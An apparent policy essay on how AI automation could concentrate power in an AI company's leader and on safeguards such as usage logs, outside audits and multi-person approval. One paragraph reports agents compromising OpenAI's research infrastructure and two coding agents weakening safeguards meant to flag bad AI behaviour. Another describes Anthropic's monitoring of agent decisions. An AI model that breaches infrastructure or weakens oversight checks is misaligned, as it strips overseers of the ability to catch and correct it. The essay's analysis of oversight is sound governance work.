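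The survey is more informative about the people who might resign. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, most of what they needed was knowledge they could take with them. Researchers who left today would lose the internal AI agents that do a growing part of their work, so they would depend more on finding an employer with equally good ones. Their threat to resign would still be credible if they had an offer from an established competitor, but it might not be if they planned to start a new company.

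### What the leader would still need

A leader who no longer needed his staff would still need chips and electricity. OpenAI notes that computing power may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, and Anthropic lists computing power and energy among the possible limits on progress. Suppliers of chips and electricity may therefore gain some of the power the staff lose.

Suppose that, in the earlier example, 15 of the 35 points go to the leader and 20 to the suppliers. He then holds 35% and needs another 15%. This is better for everyone else than the original outcome, because the staff and the outsiders together could still replace him. But he can now get the 15% from either the staff or the suppliers, so neither group can ask for much unless they cooperate. A chip supplier also has no particular reason to use its power to defend a safety team's right to delay a release.

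Investors and governments could also restrain him. Forethought thinks advanced systems could bring in trillions of dollars, which would make investors less important to a successful developer. Governments would probably keep their leverage longer because they can regulate a company or refuse to buy from it. But a government may use that power for its own ends, and Davidson and his co-authors worry about heads of state as well as chief executives. The leader's remaining dependence on these outsiders is a good reason to doubt that he will become all-powerful, but a much weaker reason to think his co-founders and staff will keep their influence.

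Competitors limit a leader in two ways. If several developers have similar systems, no single one can easily overpower a government, and Forethought agrees that the risk is much higher with a single leading developer. Competitors also give unhappy staff somewhere else to work, but only while the staff are worth hiring. If every developer automates the same work at about the same time, staff will lose their outside offers just as they lose their importance to their current employer.

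Present-day agents are also not especially obedient. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In October it disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad AI behaviour, as EconoTimes reports. A leader who replaced his staff with such agents would no longer depend on allies who might betray him, but the agents might not do what he wants. This is a strong objection for now, but it will weaken if developers make models more obedient, which they are trying hard to do for good reasons.

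AI could also help the people who supervise a leader. Altman told OpenAI's previous directors that a safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Helen Toner learned only later that it had approved one. An AI assistant with access to the safety board's records could have checked his statement in minutes. Part-time directors would probably gain more from an assistant like this than a chief executive who already has a large staff. But they would need access to the records and an assistant that the chief executive did not control. If they had to ask him for both, they would not be much better off than OpenAI's directors were in 2023.

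### Safeguards and the problems they address

Four of the many safeguards Forethought proposes are directly relevant to the bargain between a leader and his allies. Records of AI use and outside audits address the monitoring problem. Approval by several people and shared access to the strongest systems mostly address the commitment problem.

Under the proposal for records, developers would log what people ask AI systems to do, and reviewers would compare sensitive requests with the requester's duties. Anthropic already reviews its agents' activity. In August 2026 a monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000, according to 凤凰网. A second system flags about 100,000 conversations a week, and people review the 50 or so with the highest priority. This monitoring is aimed at dangerous actions by agents. To help directors restrain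 a leader, the records would also have to cover executives' requests and reach someone the leader can't dismiss.

Outside auditors who can publish their findings are useful to a board because they can check claims that directors have neither the time nor the expertise to check. In May 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a review of an Anthropic risk report's conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, partly because the survey it cited had too small a sample and its questions were too coarse.

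A later audit was harder for outsiders to check. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said, plausibly, that the information could help other developers move faster. The redactions matter less to directors, if they can read the full version, than to governments and the public, who have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence.

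Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces this plan and three measures that the company wants the public to follow: how much research AI does, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI wants developers to be required to track their progress towards AI that improves itself. These policies would help outsiders see how quickly staff are becoming replaceable, but would be less help in finding out who inside a company can direct the agents.

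Requiring several people to approve a request makes a leader's promise harder to break because he can't break it alone. Forethought suggests this for sensitive research and for projects that use a lot of computing power. If three people must approve a request, and each independently has a 30% chance of agreeing to an improper one, the chance that all three agree is about 3%. If the leader chose them for their loyalty and each has a 90% chance of agreeing, it is about 73%. Who appoints the approvers can therefore matter more than how many there are, as with boards.

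Shared access would give other people some of the leader's new power. Forethought recommends that directors, many employees and outside auditors get the same access as executives to systems that are good at strategy. In the earlier example, they would then get some of the 35 points. But more people could also misuse or leak a dangerous system, so Forethought would not share military capabilities widely and would give hacking capabilities first to people who protect critical systems.

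Forethought also proposes that a company's AI should not help executives undermine the board's or shareholders' ability to oversee them. AI workers would then refuse some orders, as human employees sometimes do. The rule would be hard to apply. If Altman had asked such an AI in April 2023 to draft his email about Adam D'Angelo's conflict of interest, it would have had to judge whether the conflict was genuine.

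The commitment problem applies to the safeguards too, since a leader who adopts them may be able to drop them later. Forethought accepts this, but argues that some safeguards are hard for a leader to remove alone and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. Suppose a leader loses 10 by keeping a rule, but would lose 60 from a staff walkout if he broke it today. He keeps it. Once AI agents can do most of the work, he would lose only 5 from a walkout, so he drops the rule. If breaking the rule also breached a government contract, and he lost a further 20 as a result, he would keep it in both cases. Staff who want such a contract have a better chance of getting one while he would still lose 60 from a walkout.
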